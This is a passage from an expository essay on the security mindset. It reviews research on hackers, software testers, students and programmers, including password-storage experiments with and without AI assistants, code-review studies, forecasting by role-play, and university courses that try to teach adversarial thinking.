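Participants mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also described pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. Someone who monitors automatically can't easily stop at home or at dinner with friends. Earlier writers on the subject hadn't mentioned these problems. Schneier, for example, made compulsive flaw-finding sound like an amusing quirk.

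It is uncertain how much of the strain comes from the mindset. Security jobs can involve emergencies at night and blame for other people's mistakes, and anxious people may be more likely to choose them. *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts* offers a parallel from interviews with people who examine child sexual abuse material every day. They described being constantly alert for signs of abuse, and said this affected their home lives. Watchfulness learned at work can evidently continue at home, but most people who look for software flaws don't see such material.

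Security can cause tension at work because it can conflict with other staff's jobs. Evripidou and Watson, in *Understanding Operational Technology Personnel's Mindsets and Their Effect on Cybersecurity Perceptions*, interviewed 72 security practitioners about the staff who run industrial systems in sectors such as water and energy. Office IT departments tend to put the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data first, while plant staff care most about the safety, reliability and availability of a physical process.

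The two sides can therefore disagree even about a software update. A security specialist may want to install it today, while a plant that can't easily shut down may have to wait for maintenance planned months or even years ahead. Both may have good reasons. The interviews give only the security practitioners' side of such disputes, including their descriptions of their colleagues' attitudes.

Evripidou and Watson also review research on why employees stop following security rules. In one theory, each person has a "compliance budget", a limited capacity for the extra effort that security demands. People stop complying when it runs out. Other researchers found that employees invent easier precautions, known as shadow security. If the compliance budget theory is right, a specialist who insists on fixing every harmless failure may use up employees' patience before a serious one occurs.

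### Hackers and software testers

Daniel Votipka, then a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers, who look for flaws so that they can be fixed. Testers usually work on a program before its release, and hackers afterwards. The main finding, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's conference page *Daniel Votipka*, is that the two groups follow similar processes but get different results, mostly because their experience differs in breadth. Someone who has examined programs from dozens of companies may recognise a mistake that someone who has tested only one product has never seen.

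This is some evidence against the idea that hackers have a rare way of thinking, and it suggests that people might improve by seeing more kinds of systems and flaws. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, a later study of methods for finding flaws, also concludes from the interviews that groups get better results overall when their members have varied experience. The PURPLE DRAGON surveys in Vietnam also relied on a mix of specialists.

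But broad experience could result from the mindset as well as substitute for it, since curious people are likely to seek out more systems to break. People who follow the same steps may also notice different things at each one, without being able to say what they noticed. Votipka's group later studied reverse engineers, who take a program apart to work out what it does. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) acknowledges that the group's earlier interviews were too broad to give details of this work, and reports observations of people doing it on real programs.

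*Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 professionals in Central Europe who are paid to attack their clients' systems. The interviewees thought it helped to spend two or three years in ordinary IT before moving into security, which fits the finding about breadth. Many had also taken part in capture-the-flag contests, in which each puzzle is built around a particular weakness. Specialists in areas such as industrial systems found these contests shallow. Interviewees commonly described a fascination with security and strong motivation, though people who lacked them had probably left the field or never entered it.

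Some of the work was less creative than its reputation suggests. Two interviewees described penetration tests, in which a tester thoroughly attacks a single target, as "catalog-based". Tests of a company's internal network usually begin with an "assumed breach", meaning the attacker is already inside. This removes the assumption that the outer defences will hold, much as Yudkowsky recommended for the password file, but it takes no special insight from the tester because it is part of the standard assignment.

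Happe and Cito stopped recruiting once interviews no longer produced new themes. This is a normal stopping rule, but it can miss unusual people. If one hacker in ten thinks in some distinctive way, a random group of 12 will include none of them about 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). This group wasn't random, because interviewees recommended other interviewees. All 12 were also men.

### What students believe about attackers

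Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, interviewed 20 computer science students, half of whom had taken a computer security course. The researchers did not mention security or privacy in their advertisements. They asked each student to plan an app for class discussions and list its features, and only then asked which features related to security or privacy.

Only four students had included either in their initial designs. This task comes closer than the other interviews to observing the mindset, because nobody had told the students that there was anything to protect. Three of the four had taken a security course, and the fourth had worked in industry. This is weak evidence that the courses help. Half of all the students had taken one, so even if the courses made no difference, there would be about a 29 percent chance that at least three of the four had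 taken one.

The interviewers then asked who might attack the app, and what hackers were like in general. The students described the same four types that home users had described in earlier research: people making mischief to show off their skills, burglars after money, skilled people working for criminals or governments, and hackers who pursue only important targets. One student said his images of hackers came from Hollywood.

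Several students thought they were too ordinary to be a target. One said she only did her coursework and watched Netflix. An intelligence service might take more interest in such a person if she later typed letters for an ambassador. Criminals who don't choose their victims individually can also attack ordinary people. Another student ran a server at home and could see automated programs constantly trying to log in. He found this a bit scary but thought his password had been strong enough.

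A doctoral student in cryptography said instead that the attacker could be any program a computer can run. This is a good threat model for a cipher because it doesn't require guessing who might be hostile. It is less useful for predicting which clerk an opponent will try to bribe, since that depends on what the opponent wants and what the clerk needs.

The students also disagreed about what was worth protecting. One said that a leak of bank transactions hadn't bothered him but was a problem for people with hidden sources of income. He may have been right about his own transactions, but a foreign intelligence service looking for officials in debt could learn a lot from everyone's transactions combined, as the watcher outside the air base did from fuel trucks and canteen hours.

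Interviewees disagreed about who was responsible for security. One student argued that a software engineer who receives a list of requirements should build what is on the list and not worry about anything else. Others gave some or all of the responsibility to the operating system, the company, a security team or the user. Another student said he would consider security in every requirement, even if nobody had asked for it, but he also wanted a separate team to take care of it. This arrangement can work if the team checks the engineer's work, but the danger is that each could leave security to the other.

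Most of the students were comfortable using other people's code. One said he had neither the time nor the skill to check millions of lines. He assumed that if 2,000 people had marked a project as a favourite on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, somebody would have spotted anything wrong, though he admitted this might be foolish. The cryptography student, who had imagined such a powerful attacker, also wanted to write as little new code as possible. That is often sensible, because a widely used encryption library is usually safer than one a student writes in a week. But popularity doesn't prove that anyone has read the code carefully, as the Heartbleed bug suggests.

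Developers can also easily mistake a broken protection for a working one. Tahaei and colleagues recount a case from earlier research in which a developer inspected the data an app was sending, saw that it looked garbled and concluded the connection was secure. But the app never checked who was at the other end, so an impostor could have set up an encrypted connection with it and read everything.

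Tahaei and colleagues found that the students' attitudes resembled those reported in earlier studies of professional developers, and suggested that such attitudes may form early. The attitudes may instead arise separately in each group, since teachers and employers both tend to reward features that visibly work. Researchers would have to follow students into their first jobs to distinguish between these explanations. The students all came from one university, and only two were native English speakers, so some hesitant answers may reflect difficulty with the language.

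*An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) points out that some academics assume developers need tools to help them with security, while others expect them to handle complex security tasks. Researchers still lack a detailed understanding of what developers know.

*From Preventive to Reactive* is a 2026 interview study of developers who use AI assistants to write code. It distinguishes preventive security behaviour, such as checking a user's input as part of writing the program, from reactive behaviour, which begins only after a test or report has revealed a problem. The title indicates a shift from the first to the second, though the researchers also had categories for developers who said they had become more attentive to security or hadn't changed. They separately recorded whether developers asked the assistant for secure code or described only what the program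 should do. A student who leaves security off a list of features might well leave it out of such a request too. Interviews may understate any decline in attention to security, because people who have stopped thinking about it may not notice that they have.

### The missing comparison with intelligence officers

None of these researchers compared intelligence or counterintelligence officers with cybersecurity staff. Happe and Cito excluded people who worked mainly in physical security or social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, although three of the 12 hackers did some social engineering as a secondary activity. The excluded specialists probably have the most in common with spies.

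Secrecy makes it difficult to compare intelligence officers with security professionals. Even security professionals in private companies are often reluctant to discuss their methods with outsiders, and intelligence officers have stronger reasons not to. But researchers could do a useful study without asking about secret work. They could give intelligence officers, security specialists and ordinary engineers the same student discussion app to plan, without mentioning security. The security specialists might worry about the login page, while the officers might ask who would want to know which students had criticised their government.

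## Experiments on getting people to think like an adversary

If researchers ask students to plan an app and don't mention security, they can see who thinks of it unprompted. To learn what a reminder would change, they also need a similar group that gets one. Several teams have run experiments like this with programmers. Others have tested whether common advice, such as putting yourself in your opponent's shoes, helps people predict what an opponent will do.

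### Storing passwords with and without a reminder

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a day to write the part of a social network that registers new users. They told ten to store the passwords securely and the other ten only that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use.

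Seven of the ten students who heard an instruction about security hashed the passwords, so that a thief couldn't simply read them. None of the ten who heard nothing about security protected the passwords. If the instruction had made no difference, there would be about a one in 650 chance that all seven were in the group that heard it.

Many of the students who left the passwords unprotected knew how to protect them. Five of them had worked with Spring, a toolkit that includes ready-made password protection, and all five could explain hashing in some depth when interviewed afterwards. Another student, whom the researchers had told to store the passwords securely, couldn't explain hashing or salting but protected the passwords well by using the toolkit's built-in features. In an earlier pilot, some students went back and added protection after the closing survey asked them about password storage.

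Knowledge mattered more once students had decided to protect the passwords. Only four of the seven who hashed them scored at least six out of seven on the researchers' scale, the level the researchers equated with good industry practice. One of the other three chose MD5 and was sure it was safe, but MD5 is an old hash function that modern computers can calculate so fast that a thief can try billions of guesses.

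Almost all the students said they would have produced something better for a real company, and some expected a supervisor or a security expert to ask for it. The result may therefore have been due to the laboratory setting, where no real passwords were at risk. The researchers first extended the experiment to 40 students, with a similar result. None of the 20 who were told nothing about security protected the passwords, compared with 12 of the 20 who were asked to.

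They then tried the task on people who thought they were doing a real job. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up whose developer had just left and hired freelance programmers online to finish its photo-sharing website. Forty-three freelancers delivered code that the researchers could assess, but the researchers left one out of the comparison because he had suspected that the job was a study.

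In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers whose instructions mentioned security hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 whose instructions didn't. Most of the second group evidently didn't think of it, even though they believed the job was real. But the researchers counted any hashing as secure, even plain MD5. By the stricter standard of six points out of seven, 5 freelancers in the first group and 2 in the second succeeded. The instruction made freelancers much more likely to do something about security, but whether it made them more likely to do it well is less clear.

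When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers replied as an ordinary client might and asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 12 then hashed the passwords. One called it "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. Eight freelancers in the study used Base64, which rewrites text in other characters that anyone can convert back without a key. One of them made much the same error as the developer who mistook garbled data for a secure connection, explaining that the clear password was no longer visible.

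*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, a 2021 study of why developers store passwords the way they do, also found that those who stored them insecurely thought they were following best practice. Reminding these developers about security doesn't help much, because they have already thought about it and believe they have dealt with it.

Developers' answers in interviews can also be unreliable. Of the 30 freelancers who said they stored passwords securely even when nobody told them to, 14 had just sent in an insecure first version.

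Money may also affect the result. When the job description asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted an offer of 100 euros, while 14 of 20 accepted 200. One freelancer asked for an extra 20 euros to add protection. Higher pay had no statistically significant effect on security, but the groups were too small to rule one out. A programmer who leaves out security may have thought of it and decided the client wasn't paying for it, which is a different problem from overlooking it.

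### The same task with AI assistants

An AI assistant could plausibly make the reminder unnecessary by suggesting hashing to a programmer who hadn't thought of it. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 21 students and 80 freelancers. They divided each sample into four groups. One group received no special instruction, one had to use an AI tool of its choice, one had to store the passwords securely, and one had to do both.

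The table compares the students' results with the earlier ones. "Good practice" means at least six points out of seven on the same scale.

| Participants | Hashed, no security instruction | Hashed, security instruction | Good practice, no security instruction | Good practice, security instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Freelancers, 2019, first submission | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
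| Students, 2023, free to choose their tools | 0 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Students, 2023, told to use AI | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The groups of five or six students are too small to support strong conclusions by themselves. None of the five students who received neither instruction got the program to store user data, so they had no data to protect. The students told to use AI finished the task more often. The AI assistants may have helped with security partly by getting the rest of the program working, which left students time to work on security.

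Individual students' behavior is more revealing than the totals. One student, whom the researchers had told to use AI, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The answer recommended bcrypt, a suitable hashing method, among several suggestions for making the program work. The student, whom the researchers had not told to consider security, adopted every suggestion except bcrypt.

Another student, in the group that had both instructions, asked ChatGPT for help with hashing and got a good answer that used bcrypt. When the bcrypt library wouldn't load, the student asked how to hash a password without adding a library. ChatGPT then gave a weaker method without a salt, which the student used. Someone who understood why the first answer was better might have noticed that the salt was missing.

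In the larger sample of freelancers, security instructions significantly improved scores, and telling freelancers to use AI as well didn't weaken the effect. Freelancers given both instructions scored higher than participants who didn't use an assistant. Some participants chose for themselves whether to use one, so part of this difference may be due to the kind of programmer who chooses to use an assistant.

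Yardim and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, 47 students and professionals worked on security-related tasks, some of them with an early OpenAI coding model. Those who had its help wrote less secure code and were more likely to think their code was secure. Participants who distrusted the model and wrote precise requests did better. In another experiment, people fixed vulnerabilities more effectively without an assistant. In a third, with 25 students, using an assistant may have improved security on a complex task.

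These results date quickly, because the AI assistants of 2026 are far more capable than those in the 2023 student sessions and may protect passwords without being asked. That would make the program safer, but it wouldn't show that the programmer had started to think about attackers. Most of these experiments measured how secure people's code was, not whether the people had become better or worse at finding flaws.

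### Missing a flaw in somebody else's code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested flaw-finding more directly. They asked people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, and said only that they were studying code review. The code had a security flaw because it did not properly check what users entered. The researchers used results from 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience.

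The researchers randomly assigned 80 participants to a version of the program with a well-known flaw, SQL injection. The program built a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed as an employee number. Someone who typed a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true could change the query's meaning and retrieve other people's records. This attack appears in textbooks and in a popular web comic.

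The other 66 participants got a program with a flaw that had no famous attack. The program accepted a quantity without checking that it was positive, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. In a holiday system, for example, a request for minus five days off might add five days to the employee's balance. Like sending ants to a stranger, this trick requires no specialist knowledge to understand, only wondering what would happen if a customer filled in the form differently.

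After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Those who hadn't found it could look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning, among those who had missed it | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

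Braz and colleagues describe developers as seven times more likely to find the flaw associated with the famous attack. That figure is an odds ratio, and the detection rate was about three times as high.

Lack of attention explains a good part of the failures to find the SQL injection vulnerability. Nearly half the people who had missed it found it once they knew there was something to find, and most of those said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. Three said they had noticed the problem the first time but hadn't been confident that it was one. Among those who never found it, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience.

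The warning helped much less with the unchecked quantity. The remaining 45 people mentioned a lack of knowledge only six times in their explanations. More often they said they hadn't paid enough attention or had concentrated on other aspects of the code. Eight mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check that participants were making an effort. These eight were looking for a security flaw and stopped when they found something else wrong. They may have lacked a skill distinct from both knowledge and attention, that of working out what a user could gain from an error.

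The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 later successes may be due to the second reading. However, nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading, which suggests that rereading alone didn't help much. The two flaws were also in different pieces of code, so fame wasn't the only difference between them. Comparing several famous flaws with several obscure ones would be more convincing.

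Even so, the result makes it less clear that people who find flaws have a general habit of asking what could go wrong. A reviewer can find SQL injection by recognising a pattern from a textbook. Recognising such patterns is useful because attackers use the same textbooks, but it doesn't help with a weakness that nobody has named.

### Imagining an opponent and acting one out

To think like an adversary, a defender has to find flaws and may also need to predict which of several actions an opponent will take. The usual advice is to imagine the situation from the opponent's side. The US Army, for example, advises looking at oneself through an adversary's eyes.

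In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the advice to think like an adversary on nine real conflicts whose outcomes were already known. They asked people to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. A group of 103 organisational behaviour students made 107 forecasts, and 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, whom the researchers counted as experts, made 101.

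The organisational behaviour students were right 33 percent of the time and the naval students 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. With only 208 forecasts, differences this small could easily be luck. The results are also compatible with a modest benefit from role thinking, but not with a large one.

Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts did much better, and their forecasts were right 60 percent of the time. Each person played one of the parties, and they talked or bargained until they reached a decision, which the researchers used as the forecast.

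One explanation is that the outcome of a conflict depends on a series of replies. A person thinking alone has to guess the first party's demand, the second's reaction and the first's response, and an error at any point can spoil the forecast. In a group, someone who wants a different outcome gives the reply. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the groups differed from the lone thinkers in number of people and in method. The 60 percent figure also came from earlier experiments, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to think or to act.

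Expertise made little difference in related studies. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts, using their own judgment, did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts weren't more accurate.

Game theorists, who study how rational opponents respond to each other, had also done worse than student role players in earlier research. The conflicts may not have suited their methods, so Green added three conflicts of the types they preferred. The game theorists did better than before, but still no better overall than students using unaided judgment. *Assessing Game Theory*, a commentary on the earlier research, notes that acting out roles improved accuracy in five of the six situations and, on average, halved the error rate of unaided judgment.

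These findings give reason to doubt that telling a security team to think like a burglar will help much. They give some support to using a *red team*, a group that attacks or tries to outwit its own side to find weaknesses, because its members can respond to what the defenders do. But the participants in these experiments chose from a short list of decisions, and an attacker's best option may be one that nobody has listed. Acting out a negotiation might show that a rival will try to bribe a clerk, but not that a typewriter can hold a transmitter.

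### Weighing rival explanations

Intelligence analysts also have to work out what an opponent has already done. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a method for this, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), to keep analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it, as Angleton did.

The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then asks which explanations each piece of evidence fits. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all of them, because it can't help to choose between them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

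Suppose an embassy finds that a rival government keeps learning its negotiating position. The embassy might have an insider or a bugged typewriter, or the rival might be good at guessing.

| Evidence | Insider | Bugged typewriter | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a skilled spy service | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The rival repeats exact phrases from drafts | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Typed papers leak, but handwritten ones don't | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
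| A search of the office found no bug | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |

The first row does not help to choose between the explanations, although an analyst who already suspected a bug might have counted it as support. There are two pieces of evidence against guesswork and one each against the insider and the typewriter, so a simple count leaves the last two tied.

But the evidence isn't equally strong. Suppose the pattern of typed papers leaking is 90 percent likely with a bugged typewriter and 15 percent likely with an insider, which favours the bug by 6 to 1. If searches miss 80 percent of well-hidden bugs, the failed search multiplies this ratio by only 0.8. Starting from even odds, and assuming that the clues are independent, the odds become 4.8 to 1 for the typewriter, or about 83 percent. Heuer himself wanted analysts to use judgment and not just add up the cells, and the result here depends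 heavily on judgment that the table can't supply.

The method would have exposed one of Angleton's errors, because the table would have shown that the existence of defectors who contradicted Golitsyn fitted every explanation. This assumes that the analyst fills in the table fairly, and Angleton might not have.

Unusually, researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on working intelligence analysts. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had recently trained in ACH with others from the same cohort who hadn't. The fifty analysts used statistics supplied by the researchers to judge how likely a person was to belong to each of several tribes, so their estimates could be checked against a correct answer.

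The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the other group. After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combined the estimates of different analysts. These two steps reduced the average error by 61 percent.

In a 2019 paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel examined what analysts wrote down while working on such a problem. Those trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. Evidence was mixed on whether the method reduced their tendency to favour one explanation, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent.

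The training was brief, so analysts who used ACH for years might do better. The problem was also much tidier than real intelligence work, where analysts aren't given accurate percentages. More importantly for adversarial thinking, none of the evidence was planted, so the experiments don't test how well ACH works against someone who is trying to mislead the analyst. A deceiver who knows that analysts look for inconsistencies can try to plant evidence that is inconsistent with the true explanation. The experiments are still a good reason not to assume that ACH improves judgment.

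### A prompt and a habit

In the password and code-review experiments, the researchers gave participants the question that a person with the security mindset is supposed to ask unprompted. The results can show what participants were able to do when prompted, but not whether they had formed a habit of asking the question themselves, which would have to last into the next month and carry over to different kinds of tasks.

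None of these experiments tested whether people who were prompted once to think about security kept doing so in later work. The students worked for a day at most and the freelancers for a few days, and the researchers didn't follow up with them. The difference between 0 of 10 and 7 of 10 students is strong evidence that instructions matter, but it is almost no help in working out how to get people to think about security without being told.

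The closest evidence about habits is the survey in the code-review experiment. Participants who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing code were more likely to find the flaw in the first review, as were those who reviewed code often. This held after the researchers accounted for courses, experience and other factors. Practice may build the habit, or people who are good at finding flaws may enjoy reviewing code and do more of it. The participants also answered after learning the study was about security, and those who had just spotted a flaw may have described themselves as more careful.

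An organisation could rely on permanent prompts instead of trying to build habits. It could mention security in every job description, or have its programming tools warn about risky code. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment with 53 programmers in which 73 percent of those who received such a warning, with advice, improved their insecure code. For a familiar problem such as password storage, prompts may well be the best use of money, because they work on programmers who have no interest in attackers.

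A single experiment doesn't show how much work repeated warnings create or whether people start to ignore them. Every warning in the code-review study was true. Suppose instead that a company reviews 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a flaw, and its reviewers do as well as the study's participants. They find 45 percent of the flaws, or nine, in the first review. If a warning then makes them reread the other 991 changes, and they find a quarter of the remaining flaws, they catch about three more. That may be worthwhile for software that runs a power station. In most offices, people would probably learn to ignore the warning long before they had reread 991 changes, so they would catch fewer than three.

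Prompts also reflect what the people who write them expect. A programmer reminded to protect passwords knows where the danger is, but 45 of the 52 people given the vaguer warning about a vulnerability didn't find the unchecked quantity. The technician who x-rayed only the electrical parts of the Moscow embassy's typewriters in 1978 already knew he was looking for a bug, and a checklist written that year would probably have included only the same parts.

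## Attempts to teach the mindset, and why teaching it is hard

A prompt can get a programmer to think about attackers for an afternoon, but teachers who want students to do it unprompted have to make it a habit for them. The University of Washington course that interested Schneier in 2008 is probably the best-known attempt.

### Security reviews of everyday things

Tadayoshi Kohno, who taught the course, agreed with Schneier that the mindset isn't natural for most people, but he thought they could develop it. In the University of Washington's *How to think like a security professional*, he asked students to imagine seeing an advertisement for a new gadget. Many people would just want to try it, while someone with the mindset would wonder how to subvert it. Kohno also taught the habit for a practical reason, which was that some of the technical material would be out of date within ten years,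 but graduates who still noticed risks could get others to help fix them.

Students had to post at least one story or comment to the course blog every week, according to the University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*. Many posts were security reviews, in which a student picked a product or an everyday arrangement and described what was worth protecting, who might attack it and where it might be weak. The student then considered defences, judged how serious the risks were and reflected on wider questions such as ethics. Students reviewed traffic lights, smart pill boxes, safe deposit boxes and dormitory rooms.

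The student who wrote about the car dealership in the University of Washington's *Security Review* (2008) had left her purse at home, so she had no identification. The car was in her husband's name, and he had dropped it off. The attendant had good reason to question her but handed over the car anyway. The student thought a thief could learn a customer's surname by listening at the counter in the morning or by chatting to people in the dealership's shuttle van.

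She nevertheless concluded that the dealership didn't need to change its policy. She reasoned that the owner would report the theft when they came to collect the car, cameras might have recorded the thief, and the penalties were heavy. She also cited a figure that two-thirds of cars stolen in the United States are recovered.

That conclusion may be wrong. Suppose the dealership returns 10,000 cars a year and checking a customer's identification takes 30 seconds. The checks would take about 83 hours a year and cost around $1,700 at $20 an hour. If a stolen car costs $20,000, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one theft every 12 years. The student didn't consider what a check would cost. She could spot the weakness as an ordinary customer, but she would have needed figures from the dealership to judge it well.

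It is encouraging that she noticed the weakness while running an errand, without a teacher assigning her something to examine. But she had to find something for the blog every week, and Schneier picked her post from many.

There is very little evidence of a lasting effect. *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*, from Kohno's laboratory at the University of Washington, cites a popular-press article in support of this exercise, but academic papers for most of its other assignments. Teachers there sometimes set the exercise twice in one term, on different technologies. An easy way to see whether students had improved would be to have markers compare the two sets of reviews without knowing which came first. Finding out whether the habit lasted would require testing graduates years later. The University of Washington (2025) was still teaching the mindset in spring 2025,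 so the staff evidently value it, but that doesn't show whether graduates keep it.

Kohno also tried teaching the mindset through science fiction. *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (Kohno and Johnson, 2011) points out that threat modelling helps only people who realise that security might matter. Kohno and Johnson had groups of up to three students choose an emerging technology and outline a story in which it unexpectedly affected people's lives. Each group then wrote two or three pages about what it had learned.

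One of the teachers' examples was a monitor that reports a diabetic child's glucose levels to the parents over the internet. A controlling parent might misuse it, and the child might want to fool it to sneak a cookie. A designer who pictures only criminals would probably overlook the child as an opponent.

Kohno and Johnson judged the exercise a success based on their own "subjective observations" and students' comments. Many students enjoyed it, and some thought about it outside class, but the teachers didn't test whether students had become better at noticing risks.

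### An exam on which students had to cheat

Four years after calling the mindset hard to teach, Schneier (2012) drew attention in *Teaching the Security Mindset* to a course whose instructors had told their students to cheat. The instructors, Gregory Conti of the US Military Academy and James Caroland of US Cyber Command, were teaching a pilot course on cyber warfare for the government.

Conti and Caroland's *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* describes an exercise named after a no-win test in *Star Trek* that Captain Kirk beats by reprogramming it. Conti and Caroland gave students little warning that they would have to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. When the students protested, the instructors explained that they expected everyone to cheat, alone or together. Anyone caught would fail, and the most creative cheat would win a prize.

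The instructors caught none of the 20 students. One student wrote the digits in Chinese. The instructors never gave out official exam paper, so another handed in a sheet he had filled in beforehand. A third learned only ten digits and made up the rest, correctly guessing that nobody would check them all. The winner printed the digits on a false textbook cover, matched the typeface and colour, and attached the cover with hairspray.

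Most of these tricks resemble tradecraft more than hacking, since they exploited the instructors' habits and trust. In the discussion afterwards, a student said he could have left answer sheets in the printer tray. The instructors often took spare paper from there, so if he had asked for a sheet, they would have handed him the answers.

The exam doesn't measure how much the students learned. The instructors admitted that they hadn't tried very hard to catch anyone, and they gave no similar test before the course or to a comparison group. They wrote that students remember cheating exercises for a long time, but gave no follow-up evidence. The students also knew they were supposed to attack something, so the exam didn't test whether they would think to do so unprompted, as the mindset is meant to make them do.

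### Building games for others to attack

Students at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic learn about attacks by designing attack games for other people to play. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2018) describes the 12-week introductory course, which takes up to 18 undergraduates. In the first week, the students play a sample game in which they break into a simulated system. They then spend several weeks learning about common attacks and trying them on practice machines in a cyber range, an isolated network where the attacks can't do any harm.

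Halfway through the course, the teachers pair weaker students with stronger ones. Each team chooses a type of attack, invents a story, divides the attack into levels and sets up the vulnerable machines. The team presents its plans to the class and then watches a member of the university's security team play a draft of its game. A week later, students from across the faculty play the games at an open day, and the teams then make their final corrections.

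In December 2017, players at the open day completed 41 questionnaires. In 32 of them, players rated a game's educational value as high or huge, and in 30 they rated its quality as very good or excellent. The ten experts who had tested the drafts rated the quality lower, with a median of "good", though nine of them thought the educational value was high.

These ratings show what people who played the games thought of them, not what their designers learned. The players had chosen to come, and most were already interested in cybersecurity. The experts gave their ratings with the students present. The teachers marked the course only as pass or fail, so there are no grades to compare.

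The teachers' observations provide a little more evidence about skill. Some teams lost a week because they realised only after presenting their plans that they had misunderstood how their chosen vulnerability worked. Having to build the attack exposed a misunderstanding that a written exam might have missed. Students were less good at predicting other people's behaviour. Only four of the ten experts finished within ten minutes of the time the designers had estimated, and the other six took about 20 minutes longer than expected on average. The unfinished drafts may have caused some of the delay. Still, predicting what another person will do is a large part of adversarial thinking, and watching someone get stuck is a good way to practise it.

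### Threat modelling as systems thinking

Teachers at Purdue University in Indiana did try to measure skill. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) examines a software engineering course in which teams of three or four students built an online library of software packages. Each team also had to persuade an imaginary customer that its system was secure.

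The students used STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers you shouldn't have). They drew a diagram of how data moved through the system and marked the boundaries where data passed between parties that shouldn't fully trust each other. They then checked the components for each kind of threat and proposed defences.

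This method can miss dangers that arise only when components interact. For example, a website might protect its login page by locking an account after five wrong passwords. But if the site also displays everyone's username, a vandal can lock out all its users.

In autumn 2023, the instructor added a lecture on systems thinking. It taught students to draw distinctions, see how parts form a whole, trace relationships and take different perspectives, including those of inside and outside attackers. Two researchers then scored each skill from 0 to 3 in reports from five randomly chosen teams in each of three terms.

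| Average score | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023, with the new lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctions | 1.60 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Parts and wholes | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Relationships | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Perspectives | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| All four | 1.65 | 1.45 | 2.55 |

The overall improvement is large, but the lecture may not have caused it. The 2023 teams also had a new tool that drew system models and listed threats automatically. More importantly, the instructor had added assignment questions explicitly about risks that arise when several components interact. The score for relationships doubled, as one might expect once students had to write about them. AI chatbots, which the course allowed, had also improved greatly since 2021.

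Of the four scores, the one for perspectives comes closest to measuring adversarial thinking, and it was no higher in autumn 2023 than in autumn 2021. It dipped in between, but with five teams a term, the dip may be due to chance.

It is also unclear how well that score measures thinking about opponents. The assignment asked teams to describe the untrusted party at each boundary, such as an outside hacker or an employee with a valid password. A 2021 team wrote only "outsider threat" and "insider threat", and scored 2. A 2023 team gave a much more detailed answer and scored 3, but it listed "Logging and Monitoring" as an untrusted party, which is a component of the system and not an opponent. The 2023 team probably understood its software better, but not necessarily the people who might attack it.

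Joshi and colleagues called the study a pilot and planned to refine the scoring. They said no earlier researchers had developed a scoring guide for this kind of threat modelling, so even an imperfect one is useful.

### How the military teaches operations security

The early practitioners of operations security learned it by doing surveys. After the Vietnam War, the US government had to teach the method to people who had never seen it used against an enemy. According to NSA's history, the agency opened a National OPSEC Course in November 1983. More than 500 middle and senior officials took it over the next six years, over 80 percent of them from outside the agency. Thousands more attended seminars and briefings.

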